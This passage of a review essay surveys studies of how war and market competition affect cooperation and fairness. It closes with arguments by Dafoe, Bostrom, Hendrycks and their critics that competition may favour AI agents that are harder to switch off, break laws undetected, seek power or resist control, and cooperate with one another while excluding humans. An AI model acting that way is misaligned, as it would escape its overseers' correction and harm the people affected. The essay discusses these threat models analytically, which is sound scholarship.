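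War did not strengthen every trait that might support cooperation. Patience is important in Galor's theory, but people in harder-hit Burundian communities were less patient and more willing to take risks. They also spent less on improving their farms.

The experiment cannot show whether people also became more generous to outsiders, because every player's partner came from their own community. Voors and colleagues also note that players may have been responding to what they expected their neighbours to do.

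### Georgia and Sierra Leone

Bauer, Cassar and colleagues ran experiments in Georgia and Sierra Leone to separate the two kinds of partner (*War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases*, 2014). In Georgia, they tested 543 children aged 3 to 12 six months after the country's week-long war with Russia in 2008. In Sierra Leone, they tested 586 adults about eight years after the civil war.

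The researchers randomly assigned each person a partner from their own group or from outside it. A Georgian child's partner was either a classmate or a child from another Georgian school. In Sierra Leone, the partner came from the same village or a distant one.

The children played for tokens they could exchange for sweets and toys. In the Sharing Game, each child could split two tokens equally with a partner or keep both. In the Envy Game, each child could choose one token for themselves and one for the partner, or two for themselves and three for the partner. The adults made similar choices for cash.

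The table gives the share of people who chose the equal split with a member of their own group. It covers children aged 7 to 12 in Georgia and adults in Sierra Leone who were 7 to 20 during the war. In Georgia, the most exposed were children still displaced from their homes. In Sierra Leone, they were people from households where one member had been killed and another injured.

| Game | Least exposed | Most exposed | P value |
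|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing Game, Georgia | 49% | 68% | 0.07 |
| Sharing Game, Sierra Leone | 32% | 57% | 0.10 |
| Envy Game, Georgia | 25% | 58% | 0.001 |
| Envy Game, Sierra Leone | 16% | 43% | 0.03 |

People exposed to war did not share more with outsiders. In Georgia, equal sharing with a child from another school fell from 51% to 32%, although this drop could be due to chance.

The results are weaker evidence of cooperation than they first appear. The equal split in the Sharing Game is cooperative, because the player gives up a token to benefit the partner. In the Envy Game, which produced the clearest results, the equal split leaves both players worse off, and the partner loses more than the player. Those results therefore show a stronger dislike of inequality, not a greater willingness to help. One Georgian girl explained that people sometimes fight if one has more than another. Bauer,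 Cassar and colleagues suggest that equality might help a group in the long run by keeping the peace, but they did not test this.

The groups were also small. In the Sharing Game in Sierra Leone, the researchers compared 12 of the 37 least exposed people with 12 of the 21 most exposed. War had no measurable effect on children under 7 and only a weak one on people over 20 at the time. This might mean social motives are easiest to change in childhood and adolescence. But the researchers calculated the upper age limit from the Sierra Leone data alone, and they say 21 would have fitted almost as well.

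### Who was attacked, and who was left to ask

Survivors may differ from other people for reasons other than war's effect on them. Cooperative people may be more likely to join a village defence force, and so to be hurt or lose relatives. Attackers may target community leaders. Selfish people may be more likely to leave and not come back. Each of these would make violence appear to increase cooperation.

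Suppose half of a village's 100 people are generous, and an attack drives out 10% of the generous people and 30% of the others. The village is left with 45 generous people and 35 others, so the generous share rises from 50% to 56% even though nobody has become more generous.

Researchers have several ways to deal with this:

- They look for wars in which attackers had little chance to choose their victims. In Georgia, most of the damage came from aircraft, artillery and tanks, and the soldiers did not know the local people.
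- They test whether earlier characteristics predict who suffered. In Burundi, a community's literacy, ethnic mix and voting record did not predict how many of its people died.
- They compare neighbours, which removes differences between regions. The results in Georgia and Sierra Leone held up within the same school or village.
- They check who is missing. Fewer than 14% of the Burundian households dropped out between surveys in 1998 and 2007. In Uganda, Christopher Blattman began with a list of people from before the war, traced the survivors and tried to account for the dead.

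Voors and colleagues also used distance from the capital and altitude to predict how much violence each community suffered, then tested whether people in communities with more predicted violence were more generous. They were, and the estimated effect was larger than in the earlier analysis. But this method works only if distance and altitude affect generosity only through violence. The researchers admit this is open to dispute, since people near the capital may also trade more. None of the checks can rule out unmeasured differences, and nobody had run the games in Burundi before the war.

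Memory can also introduce error, because generous or active people may be more likely to report what happened to their neighbours and relatives, or to think of themselves as victims. Hoch, Pondorfer and Shkola (2025), in *Conflict and social capital*, measured exposure in two ways in a survey of Ukrainians during the Russian invasion. People who reported more experience of war were more prosocial, meaning more inclined to help others. But when the researchers measured exposure by the location of recorded war events, people with more exposure behaved less prosocially. The two measures may capture different things, since a shell can land near someone who suffers no personal loss. Still, two studies that each used only one of these measures could have reached opposite conclusions.

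### What later studies found

In *What do we know about how armed conflict affects social cohesion?*, Fiedler (2023) reviewed fifty studies and questioned the early ones' optimism. Fiedler found that only political participation often rises after conflict. Participation can rise while trust falls, and studies found both changes in Kosovo, according to FREE Policy Briefs (2025).

*Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló 2025), the largest synthesis so far, reanalyses data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries. The table shows how many standard deviations each outcome changes when exposure to violence rises by one standard deviation. The last column includes only studies with stronger designs, such as those that rely on accidents of timing or geography to explain who was exposed.

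| Outcome | All studies | Stronger designs |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of social groups | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Altruism | 0.05 (not significant) | Below zero (not significant) |
| Trust in people generally | About zero | About zero |
| Trust in one's own group | 0.05 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Identification with one's own group | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Antagonism towards wartime enemies | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Sense of threat from wartime enemies | 0.08 | 0.09 |
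| Distrust of enemies or discrimination against them | 0.06 | 0.02 (not significant) |

These effects are small, though they are on a different scale from those in the 2016 synthesis. If violence affected half the people in a study, the gap between them and the rest would be twice the figure in the table.

Barceló also tested for publication bias, which arises when researchers publish striking results and leave others unpublished. After correction for this bias, the effect on group membership was no longer significant, but the effects on antagonism towards enemies and trust in one's own group remained. Studies that relied on people's own reports of violence also found larger effects on group membership than other studies did, but not larger effects on antagonism towards enemies.

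The evidence now supports a modest increase in people's attachment to their own group, and probably in their trust in it. It is less clear whether they also give up more for its members. Barceló's measure of altruism does not separate gifts to neighbours from gifts to outsiders, so it could miss an increase like the one that Bauer, Blattman and colleagues found. But Kibris, Pickard and Uler (2024), in *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, separated the two in a natural experiment with real donations, and found that people exposed to armed conflict gave no more to their own group than other people did, and less to outsiders. Kibris and Cesur, in *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?*, likewise found little sign of increased cooperation among Turkish conscripts exposed to conflict, but more opposition to resolving conflicts peacefully.

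War widens the gap between how people treat their own group and how they treat others in both the 2016 synthesis and the donation experiment. The gap widens in the synthesis because people help their own group more, but in the experiment because they help outsiders less, so overall cooperation declines there.

War's effect on how people treat outsiders depends on whether those outsiders were the enemy. Barceló found that violence hardened attitudes towards former enemies, with little sign of fading over time. It did not consistently make people less tolerant of groups that had no part in the war, and some studies found that victims were more willing to help refugees. Attitudes hardened more reliably than behaviour. The measure that includes how people divide money between their own group and the enemy showed only a small effect in studies with stronger designs.

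People may be responding to danger as well as to group membership. *War exposure, altruism and the recalibration of welfare tradeoffs* describes an experiment in which 1,521 refugees from Syria and Iraq were less generous towards outsiders, men and younger people, all of whom tend to seem more threatening. Exposure to war strengthened this bias. War can also divide a nation under attack. Mayer, Dollmann and colleagues (2024) studied Ukrainians in December 2022 and found a divide between those who had stayed in the country and those who had left (*Armed conflict as a threat to social cohesion*).

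Some disagreements come from how researchers score the games. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues count rejecting an unfair offer in an ultimatum game as prosocial, because the person gives up money to punish unfairness. Barceló counts accepting the offer as prosocial. If war makes people more willing to punish unfairness, as one small study of older Israelis found during the 2006 war with Hezbollah, it will raise prosociality by the first measure and lower it by the second.

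Ten countries account for almost half of the studies, and Barceló finds that wars in Africa and Asia are understudied relative to their length and severity. Half of the studies measured outcomes between 4 and 22 years after the violence, so they provide little evidence on whether children inherit their parents' changed attitudes.

### Response to threat and selection

In the Price equation, even a large and lasting rise in generosity counts as selection only if generous people, or groups with more of them, contribute more to the next generation. When a villager starts sharing after an attack, average generosity rises without any such difference. If we treat the villager after the attack as the successor of the villager before it, the change belongs in the transmission term, E(w Δz).

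These studies are designed to exclude selection. If selfish people leave and generous people remain, as in the village example, or if attackers kill the bravest defenders, researchers treat the effect as a bias to remove. But both are ways war could change how common a trait is. Comparisons within a village also cannot detect competition between villages, because everyone compared belongs to the same one.

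The response might still be a product of selection in the distant past. If groups that cooperated under attack survived more often, people may have inherited a tendency to cooperate when attacked. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues describe two versions of this idea. In the genetic version, war makes people favour their own group. In the version that combines genes and culture, war makes people follow local norms more strictly, whatever those norms are. People would then attend more rituals if their community values religious ritual, and share more if it expects sharing.

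Other dangers seem to have similar effects, so it is harder to attribute the increase in cooperation to war in particular. In the 2016 synthesis, cooperation increased at least as much among victims of crime as among victims of war, and some studies found increases after earthquakes and tsunamis. In Burundi, severe drought was also associated with more generosity, though excess rain and crop disease had no significant effect. People may have evolved to rely on their neighbours in any emergency, or they may learn that they need them.

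Bauer, Blattman and colleagues doubt that self-interest explains the whole response. People who had lived through war gave more even in anonymous games, where they had nothing to gain, and the effects appeared in children and lasted long after the danger had passed. The researchers think a change in people's values or in their respect for norms is more likely, but say the evidence is not decisive.

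War could affect later selection if attacked communities became more generous and passed this on to their children. They would then differ more from communities that escaped attack, which would raise F, the share of variation that lies between groups. If generosity then helped them survive the next war, it could spread. To test this, researchers would need to measure generosity in many communities before a war, then record which ones held together, which scattered and whose customs the refugees adopted. Most existing studies begin after the war, so they include only the people and communities that are still there.

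## How markets and rivalry between firms affect fairness and trust

Most competition today is peaceful. Companies, including AI developers, compete for customers, workers and investors, and the losers shrink or close. Writers have long disagreed about what this does to people's morals. Montesquieu wrote in the eighteenth century that commerce "polishes and softens barbaric ways", and Adam Smith also expected markets to have a civilizing effect. Karl Marx and Thorstein Veblen thought markets would make people alienated and dishonest.

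People who trade more tend to treat strangers more fairly, and workers in competitive industries are more trusting. But when researchers make people compete with one another in experiments, participants behave slightly worse on average. Much of the conflict between these findings seems to arise because "competition" covers very different situations.

### Fair offers in 15 societies

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) reports experiments with 2,148 people in 15 populations, from foragers in Tanzania to wage workers in Missouri. Participants played the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a third-party punishment game, in which an onlooker can pay to fine a player who divides the money unfairly. Players were anonymous and divided a sum worth a day's local wages.

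The researchers measured market integration by the share of a household's calories that it bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. The share averaged zero among the Hadza foragers and 100% in Missouri and in Accra, Ghana.

People in more market-integrated communities made fairer offers. In the dictator game, going from 0 to 100% market integration was associated with people giving away about 17 percentage points more of the money, a large difference given that average gifts ranged from 26% to 47% across the populations. The increase was about 10 points in the ultimatum game and 11 in the third-party game. These figures adjust for age, sex, education, income, wealth, religion, household size and community size.

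The dictator game comes closest to measuring values, but Henrich and colleagues think that players who know nothing about their partner default to local norms for dealing with people outside lasting relationships, and that the game therefore does not measure kindness in general. A Hadza forager who gives little to an anonymous stranger may still share generously in camp.

Such norms have other sources besides markets. The Au of Papua New Guinea buy only 1% of their calories, yet they made relatively high offers, as they had in an earlier round of the project. In the dictator game, market integration accounts for 52% of the variation between the populations' average gifts, but all the predictors together explain only about a tenth of the differences between individuals.

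The correlation also doesn't establish which is cause and which is effect. Traders may prefer to deal with communities that already treat strangers fairly, and fair-minded people may move to places with markets. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, a review of this research, cites evidence against the migration explanation. In 57 Ethiopian communities, customary rights tie people to their land, so selective migration cannot explain why those with more exposure to markets behaved more prosocially towards anonymous people.

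Experiments in Greenland gave 543 people in 13 villages a chance to break rules, and compared those who took part in markets with others in the same villages who did not. According to the researchers' summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022), market participants behaved more morally towards anonymous others and treated strangers and fellow villagers alike, while people outside the market behaved better towards fellow villagers than towards strangers.

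This is the opposite of parochial cooperation, and it differs from what most researchers found among survivors of war. Because the researchers compared people within the same villages, differences between villages can't explain the result. Unmeasured differences between people who choose to enter the market and those who don't could still explain it, although the result held after the researchers controlled for income, childhood background, kinship and several other factors.

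### Markets and morals in folklore

In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) looked for traces of older values in the traditional stories of 943 societies. The folklorist Yuri Berezkin had catalogued 2,564 motifs, each a short summary of a story or image, and recorded which societies had them. Other researchers had then used text analysis to identify the concepts in each motif.

Enke scored a society's markets by the share of 30 concepts, such as "trade" and "profit", that appear in its folklore. He scored its morality in four ways:

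- Prosociality is the number of concepts like sharing and helping minus the number of concepts like selfishness.
- Trust is the share of trust-related concepts that appear.
- Moral universalism compares concepts like justice and tolerance with concepts like family, homeland and obedience.
- Moral emotions are guilt, shame and anger.

Societies that scored one standard deviation higher on market concepts scored, on average, 0.29 standard deviations higher on prosociality, 0.41 higher on trust, 0.40 higher on universalism and 0.44 higher on moral emotions. The pattern also held between neighbouring societies less than 100 kilometres apart.

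Schools and courts are unlikely to explain why trading societies tell more stories about fairness to everyone. Enke tested whether markets are simply a sign of a more modern society by scoring folklore for education and for legal and political institutions. Both scores were negatively related to moral universalism, while markets were positively related to it.

To check whether markets cause the difference, Enke used two geographic features that encourage trade: closeness to historical trade routes, and ecological diversity, which gives neighbours different goods to exchange. He then tested whether the part of the markets score that these features predict also predicts morality. It did, and the estimates for universalism were three to four times as large as before. The effect on trust was no longer significant when Enke compared only societies within the same modern country.

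The estimates may be larger because errors in the markets score had hidden part of the effect, or because trade routes also affect values in other ways. Enke's method for measuring distance to these routes comes from a study of how trade helped spread Islam, and a religion that merchants bring may itself change people's stories. Enke found similar results with ecological diversity alone, which is less open to this objection.

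The study's measure of values is a bigger weakness. Enke admits that counting concepts ignores their context, so a tale that mocks a generous fool counts the same as one that praises a generous king. A single story about a dishonest merchant can also raise a society's scores for both markets and justice. The study supports the link Henrich and colleagues found and extends it to many more societies, but it measures what people told stories about rather than how they behaved.

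Both studies are mainly about exchange. A village that buys its food from strangers need not compete with them, and both sides gain if the deal is honest. Henrich and colleagues suggest that norms of fair dealing spread because societies with them traded more successfully, and others then imitated or joined those societies. That would be cultural group selection, but neither study observed it happening.

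### Firms under pressure

Companies provide a more direct test because they are groups that compete and often fail. In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* (2018), Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele tested whether competition between firms makes their workers more trusting. Their proxy for cooperative values was a standard survey question about whether people in general can be trusted.

One proposed explanation for how competition between firms builds trust starts with free-riding at work. A monopoly can survive when employees shirk, but in a competitive industry, a company full of shirkers closes and everyone loses their job. Workers there have to put more effort into the common task. They see their colleagues cooperating, come to expect it, and extend that expectation to people outside the firm.

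In a 2004 survey of 614 American workers, researchers found that workers in more competitive industries were more likely to trust others. They measured competition by the share of an industry's sales that did not go to its 50 largest firms. The results imply that the share of workers who trust others would be almost 10 percentage points higher in an industry where those firms make 30% of sales than in one where they make 80%. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for many features of the workplace.

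Francois and colleagues then used a change in banking law. From the 1970s, American states began, at different times, to let banks from other states operate within their borders. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and more closed. Trust did not change for the first three years after a state's reform, then began to rise. The researchers estimate that the share of people who trusted others grew by 1.6 percentage points a year more than it would have without the reform.

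That estimated effect seems too large to continue for long, since it would add 16 points in a decade. Easier credit may also have raised trust by making people better off, without changing how they worked together. But trust was not trending upward before the reforms, which makes it less likely that trusting states reformed first.

A German survey that followed the same people over time showed that workers became more trusting when competition in their industry increased. *Competition builds trust*, the researchers' VoxEU column on the work, reports that trust was higher among people who had worked in competitive industries for longer. The researchers also found that this was not simply because trusting people chose those industries.

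Finally, the researchers ran a public goods game in France, once in its usual form and once with competition between groups. In the competitive version, an unsuccessful group received nothing, which made contributing riskier. Players still contributed more in every round than in the usual version, and their contributions did not decline over time. They also reported more trust in people generally, according to the University of British Columbia's press release on the study, *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers*.

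Higher contributions do not necessarily mean that players cared more about their group. Suppose each of four players has put 10 tokens into a pot, and every token in the pot pays half a token to each player. Each player receives 20. An extra token costs its owner 1 and returns 0.5, so a selfish player keeps it. Now suppose a group receives its pot only if it beats a rival, and the extra token raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. Contributing the token raises the player's expected return from 10 to about 11.3. The gain of 1.3 exceeds the cost of 1, so even a selfish player would contribute when the groups compete.

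Self-interest would not explain much in a company with thousands of employees, where one person's effort hardly affects whether the firm survives. Such a worker is in the same position as Turchin's army volunteer. Higher trust in people outside the group is also harder to explain by self-interest. But trust is partly a belief about how others behave, and someone who works among reliable colleagues may expect other people to be reliable without being any more generous.

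Francois and colleagues present their results as a test of cultural group selection, and point out that firms fail much faster than clans in New Guinea did. But their results show people responding to competition, much as villagers responded to war. To observe selection, they would need to know whether the firms that failed had less cooperative workers than the firms that survived. Smith proposes instead that people evaluate and redesign their groups' rules out of self-interest. This could produce the same pattern if managers under pressure find better ways to stop shirking.

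### The mouse experiment and its retest

The best-known evidence that markets damage morals comes from *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), an experiment in which people in Germany chose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were healthy but left over from research, and laboratories would normally have killed them. Participants watched a video of mice being killed with gas, and the researchers carried out the participants' choices.

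In an experiment described in Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die. Others bargained as buyers and sellers over how to split €20. If they agreed, the mouse died; otherwise it lived and they got nothing. Of the people who decided alone, 46% accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less. Among sellers, the figure was 72% when they faced a single buyer and 76% in a market with seven buyers and nine sellers.

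These conditions differed in the number of rounds as well as the presence of a market, because people who decided alone did so once while the traders played ten rounds. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023) therefore varied the two factors separately.

An experiment in Zurich replaced the mouse used in an earlier study with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation for a leprosy patient in India. Participants could let the donation go ahead or take a share of 20 francs for themselves. In the market version, two people bargained over the split for three minutes, and the donation was lost if they agreed. In the other version, one person decided which splits to accept. Almost everyone in a separate group of 62 people expected others to call taking the money inappropriate.

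The table shows the share of people willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less. For the ten-round versions, it uses the lowest amount each person accepted in any round, as Falk and Szech did.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a market | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining in a market | 42% | 75% |

The difference between the top left and bottom right figures reproduces the mouse result almost exactly, but most of it comes from the number of rounds. With the same number of rounds, the market had no significant effect.

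Part of the effect of repetition comes from how the researchers counted. Anyone who took the money in even one of the ten rounds counted as having taken it, so people who decided ten times had more chances to be counted. Bartling and colleagues found that about 40% of the people who decided ten times without a market never changed their price. Among them, the share who accepted 10 francs or less was the same as in the one-round version.

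The counting method explains at most part of the difference between the ten-round and one-round results. When the researchers used each person's median price instead of the lowest, about 57% accepted 10 francs or less in each of the two ten-round versions, still well above the figures for one round. People may feel that a good deed in one round entitles them to a selfish choice in another, which psychologists call moral licensing.

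The retest removes the main reason to blame the market in the mouse experiment, but it does not show that markets are harmless. With about 100 people in each condition, the ten-round results are consistent with anything from a 7-point improvement to a 17-point deterioration. Bartling and colleagues say their findings do not settle whether markets affect morals in general. Repetition is also normal in business, where a manager who chooses between profit and a stranger's welfare every week has many more chances to lapse than someone who chooses once. But repeated choices also give more chances to lapse to an official who never deals with a market.

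### Forty-five experiments on one question

Each of these teams chose its own way to represent competition and measure morality. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tested how much that choice matters. They invited teams from around the world to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Each experiment had to include one condition with competition and one without, pay participants real money and avoid deception.

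Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organizers picked 50 at random, and 45 of these teams delivered working software. In January 2022, the organizers ran all 45 experiments together and randomly assigned 18,123 people to them, about 400 to each, so differences between the results are unlikely to come from differences in who took part.

Three examples show how much the designs varied:

- Participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning £0.10 for each correct answer. With competition, they earned another £0.70 if they reported a higher score than a random rival. The team measured how much people exaggerated.
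- Participants moved sliders to the middle of a scale. With competition, the best of 25 players won £10. Everyone then chose how much of £0.50 to give to charity.
- Participants turned words into numbers. With competition, they received symbolic medals for their rank in a group of four. Each player could then pay a small amount to raise or lower the others' earnings.

In the puzzle experiment, competition makes lying more profitable, so people may lie more even if they value honesty as much as before. The slider experiment is a better test of whether values change, because giving to charity does not affect who wins.

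Across the 45 experiments in the study by Huber and colleagues, competition made moral behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). This would move a person from the 50th percentile of moral behaviour to about the 47th. Behaviour under competition was significantly worse in seven experiments and significantly better in two, at the 5% level, and the rest showed no clear effect. The study included every completed experiment, so publication bias cannot explain the average.

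The results varied much more than expected from chance alone. With 400 people in an experiment, the typical sampling error was 0.108 standard deviations. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects also varied across designs, with a standard deviation of 0.169. If these effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three out of ten designs.

This makes any single study less informative than its own statistics suggest. The uncertainty about the general question combines the error from sampling with the variation between designs:

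√(0.108² + 0.169²) ≈ 0.20

If a researcher picks one design at random and runs it, the result will fall between −0.48 and +0.31 about 95% of the time, where negative numbers mean worse behaviour. Even with an unlimited number of participants, the range would only narrow to between −0.42 and +0.25. A researcher could therefore measure the effect in one experiment perfectly and still get the direction of the average effect wrong.

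The mouse experiment looks unusual by this standard. The rise from 46% to 72% converts to an effect size of about −0.6 by a common method, outside the range that Huber and colleagues would expect from a single design. In the leprosy experiment, the difference between the ten-round versions with and without a market is about −0.14, close to the average. This fits the conclusion that repetition inflated the original result, though the gap could also come from using a live mouse in a laboratory rather than a short online task. The public goods game in France is also a single design, so its result calls for the same caution.

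Huber and colleagues found that three features of the designs together explained at most 6% of the variation in true effects: the type of moral behaviour, whether people competed for money, and whether behaving badly helped them win. Other researchers' ratings of a design's quality did not predict its result either. The average effect shrinks to about −0.065 without the four experiments in which dropout rates differed between the two conditions.

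All the participants were English speakers recruited online, and they competed briefly against strangers. The average may not apply to colleagues or to companies that compete in the same market for years.

### Rivals, partners and outsiders

The positive and negative findings mostly come from different kinds of rivalry. In the French experiment, groups competed and each player gained from the others' contributions. In the puzzle experiment, individuals competed and a liar could take the bonus from an honest rival. As in the Price equation, competition between groups can favor cooperation while competition between individuals works against it. Companies contain both kinds of competition, because employees who depend on one another also compete for promotion.

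Competition inside a group does not always favour selfish people. Kosse and Tincani (2020), in *Prosociality predicts labor market success around the world*, analysed data on about 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that more prosocial people did better in the labour market. They may do better because employers and colleagues can choose whom to work with, and prefer people who do not cheat them. Success may also make people more generous, so the correlation does not prove that generosity leads to success, but it is evidence against the assumption that cooperators generally fall behind.

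The effect of individual rivalry may also depend on where people live. Chen and Reinhart (2025), in *Markets and morality*, randomly assigned workers in several countries to different market conditions. In low-income countries, paying workers according to their rank strengthened their commitment to following moral rules even when breaking them would produce a better result overall. This was especially true of how they thought about treating outsiders. In richer countries, rank-based pay weakened this commitment and had no significant effect on attitudes to outsiders or on donations. It is hard to say which result is better for cooperation, since a person who breaks a rule to help more people may be acting generously.

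Fair dealing is easier to sustain when a cheated partner can respond. A trader who sells bad grain loses customers if they find out and can buy elsewhere. In large communities, news about cheats travels less reliably, and Henrich and colleagues found that people there were more willing to pay to punish unfair offers. Their model predicts that the most common response is to accept any offer in a community of 50 and to reject anything below an equal split in a community of 5,000.

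But punishment is not a complete explanation, because people in market societies also gave more in the dictator game, where nobody could punish them. And when Henrich and colleagues added an onlooker who could impose fines, average offers usually fell. They do not know why, but people may feel less responsible for being fair when someone else has the job of enforcing fairness.

Those outside the market have the least protection. Neither the mouse nor the leprosy patient could refuse the deal, take their business elsewhere or punish the traders. Buyer and seller could cooperate at the victim's expense. Competition between firms can harm outsiders too, because a team that works well together may also be good at hiding pollution or evading tax. Most of the evidence that markets make people fairer concerns how they treat the people they deal with, including strangers.

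The experiments also don't show how markets can select against scruples. A participant who refused to sell the mouse lost a few euros and stayed in the experiment, but a factory owner who refuses to employ children may lose orders to a cheaper rival and have to close. Child labour can then spread through an industry even if no owner's values change, because the owners who object to it have gone out of business. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to follow competing firms over many years and record how each firm treated outsiders, whether laws or customers made that treatment costly, and which firms failed.

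## The argument that competition among AI systems will erode human values

Some researchers expect advanced AI to make losses like the scrupulous factory owner's much more common. They argue that companies, governments and eventually AI systems will compete so hard that those who give up a human value to gain an advantage will win, and the value will fade.

The main writers on this subject say that competition among AI systems could erode human values, or probably will, but not that it must. Critics reply that people choose which AI systems to copy, or that an agent can compete hard and still keep its goals. Both replies are reasonable, but competition may undermine the conditions they depend on.

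### Trading values for performance

In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who now works at Google DeepMind, starts from the race to build advanced AI. Safety testing takes time, so a developer in a close race is tempted to do less of it. Dafoe points out that the same pressure applies to any value that conflicts with competitive performance, and he calls the resulting loss "value erosion." He suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In the long run, he thinks, competition could help spread countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values.

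Competition could erode human values in two ways. People may give up their values under pressure, though they could return to them when it eases. Or people who keep their values may lose their resources to those who don't, which is selection. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Dafoe combines the two, saying that once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to the fitter group.

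UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a formal model of the first process. In the model, strong competition can make the race to build artificial general intelligence riskier when firms see enormous value in being first and unsafe development could be catastrophic. This supports Dafoe's starting point, but the result concerns only safety and assumes that being first is worth that much.

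### Bostrom's two scenarios

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines where selection might lead in a future with "uploads", software copies of human minds that can duplicate themselves and exchange parts.

In one scenario, uploads outsource more and more of their thinking. An upload buys arithmetic from a specialist module, then language, then decisions about its own life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, so rivals gradually replace them. The economy might end up full of clever modules that produce great wealth, but with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

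In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but lose most of what makes life worthwhile. We enjoy humour, love, play and art because of inclinations that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom sees no guarantee that these inclinations will stay useful, since the most successful worker of the future might do dull work without a break.

People have competed throughout their history and still dance and tell jokes. Bostrom argues that this could change, partly because people today are unusually free from selection. Many couples have far fewer children than they could support, and even people who want large families reproduce slowly. The economy has therefore grown faster than the population, which leaves people with income to spare. Uploads, however, could copy themselves almost instantly. Unless something limited the copying, average income would fall towards the minimum needed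 to survive.

This explanation is incomplete, because people also danced in the Stone Age. Bostrom suggests that such activities survived as hard-to-fake signals of health, skill or wealth. Future agents might not need these signals, since an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. Some hard-to-fake signals are also not worth preserving. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed for prestige by destroying their own wealth.

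Bostrom also doubts that past progress is good evidence about the future. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to think about the question would live on one of the others and see a long record of success. This resembles the survivorship bias that Galor raised about ancient states. Bostrom's argument is a good reason not to treat the rise of intelligent life as inevitable, but it matters less for recorded history, where we can compare societies that flourished with others that failed.

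Agents with human values could survive and still end up with only a small share of resources. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends some of its wealth on music and leisure and grows by 8%. After 120 years, the second group is about 10,000 times as rich as it was, but its share of total wealth has fallen from a half to a tenth. If each round of growth took a day instead of a year, this would happen in four months. Bostrom would still call this outcome a disaster, because most resources would go to agents that do nothing worthwhile with them.

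Bostrom argues that if evolution leads to either scenario by default, only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent it. He does not claim that either scenario will happen. A singleton could tax the agents that threaten human values and subsidize those that share them, whereas a single country that tried this would fall behind its rivals. Bostrom doubts that a free market would solve the problem, partly because everyone who wants human values to survive would benefit if others paid to preserve them, and so has a reason not to pay.

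The proposal is less extreme than it sounds, since Bostrom's definition includes a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code with some means of enforcement. But if the economist Robin Hanson is right that harsh competition drove most past innovation, a world that suppressed competition might give up much of its future progress. The expensive new fortresses that European rulers built in response to cannon fit Hanson's claim, but the fishing rights that the fishers of Alanya worked out are a small example of innovation without a rival group.

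### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Bostrom leaves open whether competition will favour agents that threaten human values. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that it probably will:

1. AI agents will vary, because companies, armies and individuals will want them for different purposes.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and adapt designs that work.
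3. Some agents will spread more than others, because they are cheaper, more useful or harder to switch off.
4. Natural selection acts wherever these three conditions hold, so it will act on AI.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which spreads an agent's own traits at the expense of others.
6. The mechanisms that produced cooperation in nature will not protect humans.
7. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish towards humans, unless people intervene.

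An example with two companies shows why Hendrycks accepts the fifth premise. One company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has all of the first agent's options, plus illegal ones. Even if it rarely breaks the law, it will do better when breaking the law is profitable, so other companies will copy it.

For the sixth premise, he goes through the mechanisms one by one. People return favours because they need each other, but very capable AIs may need nothing from humans. Animals help their relatives, and AIs are more closely related to one another than to us. Competition between groups could make AIs cooperate, but groups made up only of AIs would probably do better than groups that included humans, so AIs would cooperate with one another and exclude humans.

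In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet the first three conditions, which come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. But they point out that dog breeding meets them too, and many dogs are obedient and gentle. The conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones, and the Price equation has the same limitation.

Hendrycks also uses the word "selfish" broadly, applying it even to an AI that puts people out of work without aiming to. Boudry and Friederich note that one could call a cocker spaniel's genes selfish, because they spread by making dogs that people find cute. Selfishness in this sense is harmless. The danger comes from agents that seek power or resist control, and Hendrycks needs a separate reason to expect competition to favour them.

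### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better model for AI than evolution in the wild. An animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. Breeders often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from breeding, so aggression towards humans became a disadvantage. Similarly, developers decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, and they can reject systems that show signs of deceit or a desire for power.

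Domestication does not always make animals safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army may want the most lethal AI it can get. Hendrycks also replies that the people who choose AI systems are under pressure themselves. If companies must choose whatever keeps them competitive, their choices will favour much the same traits as natural selection would.

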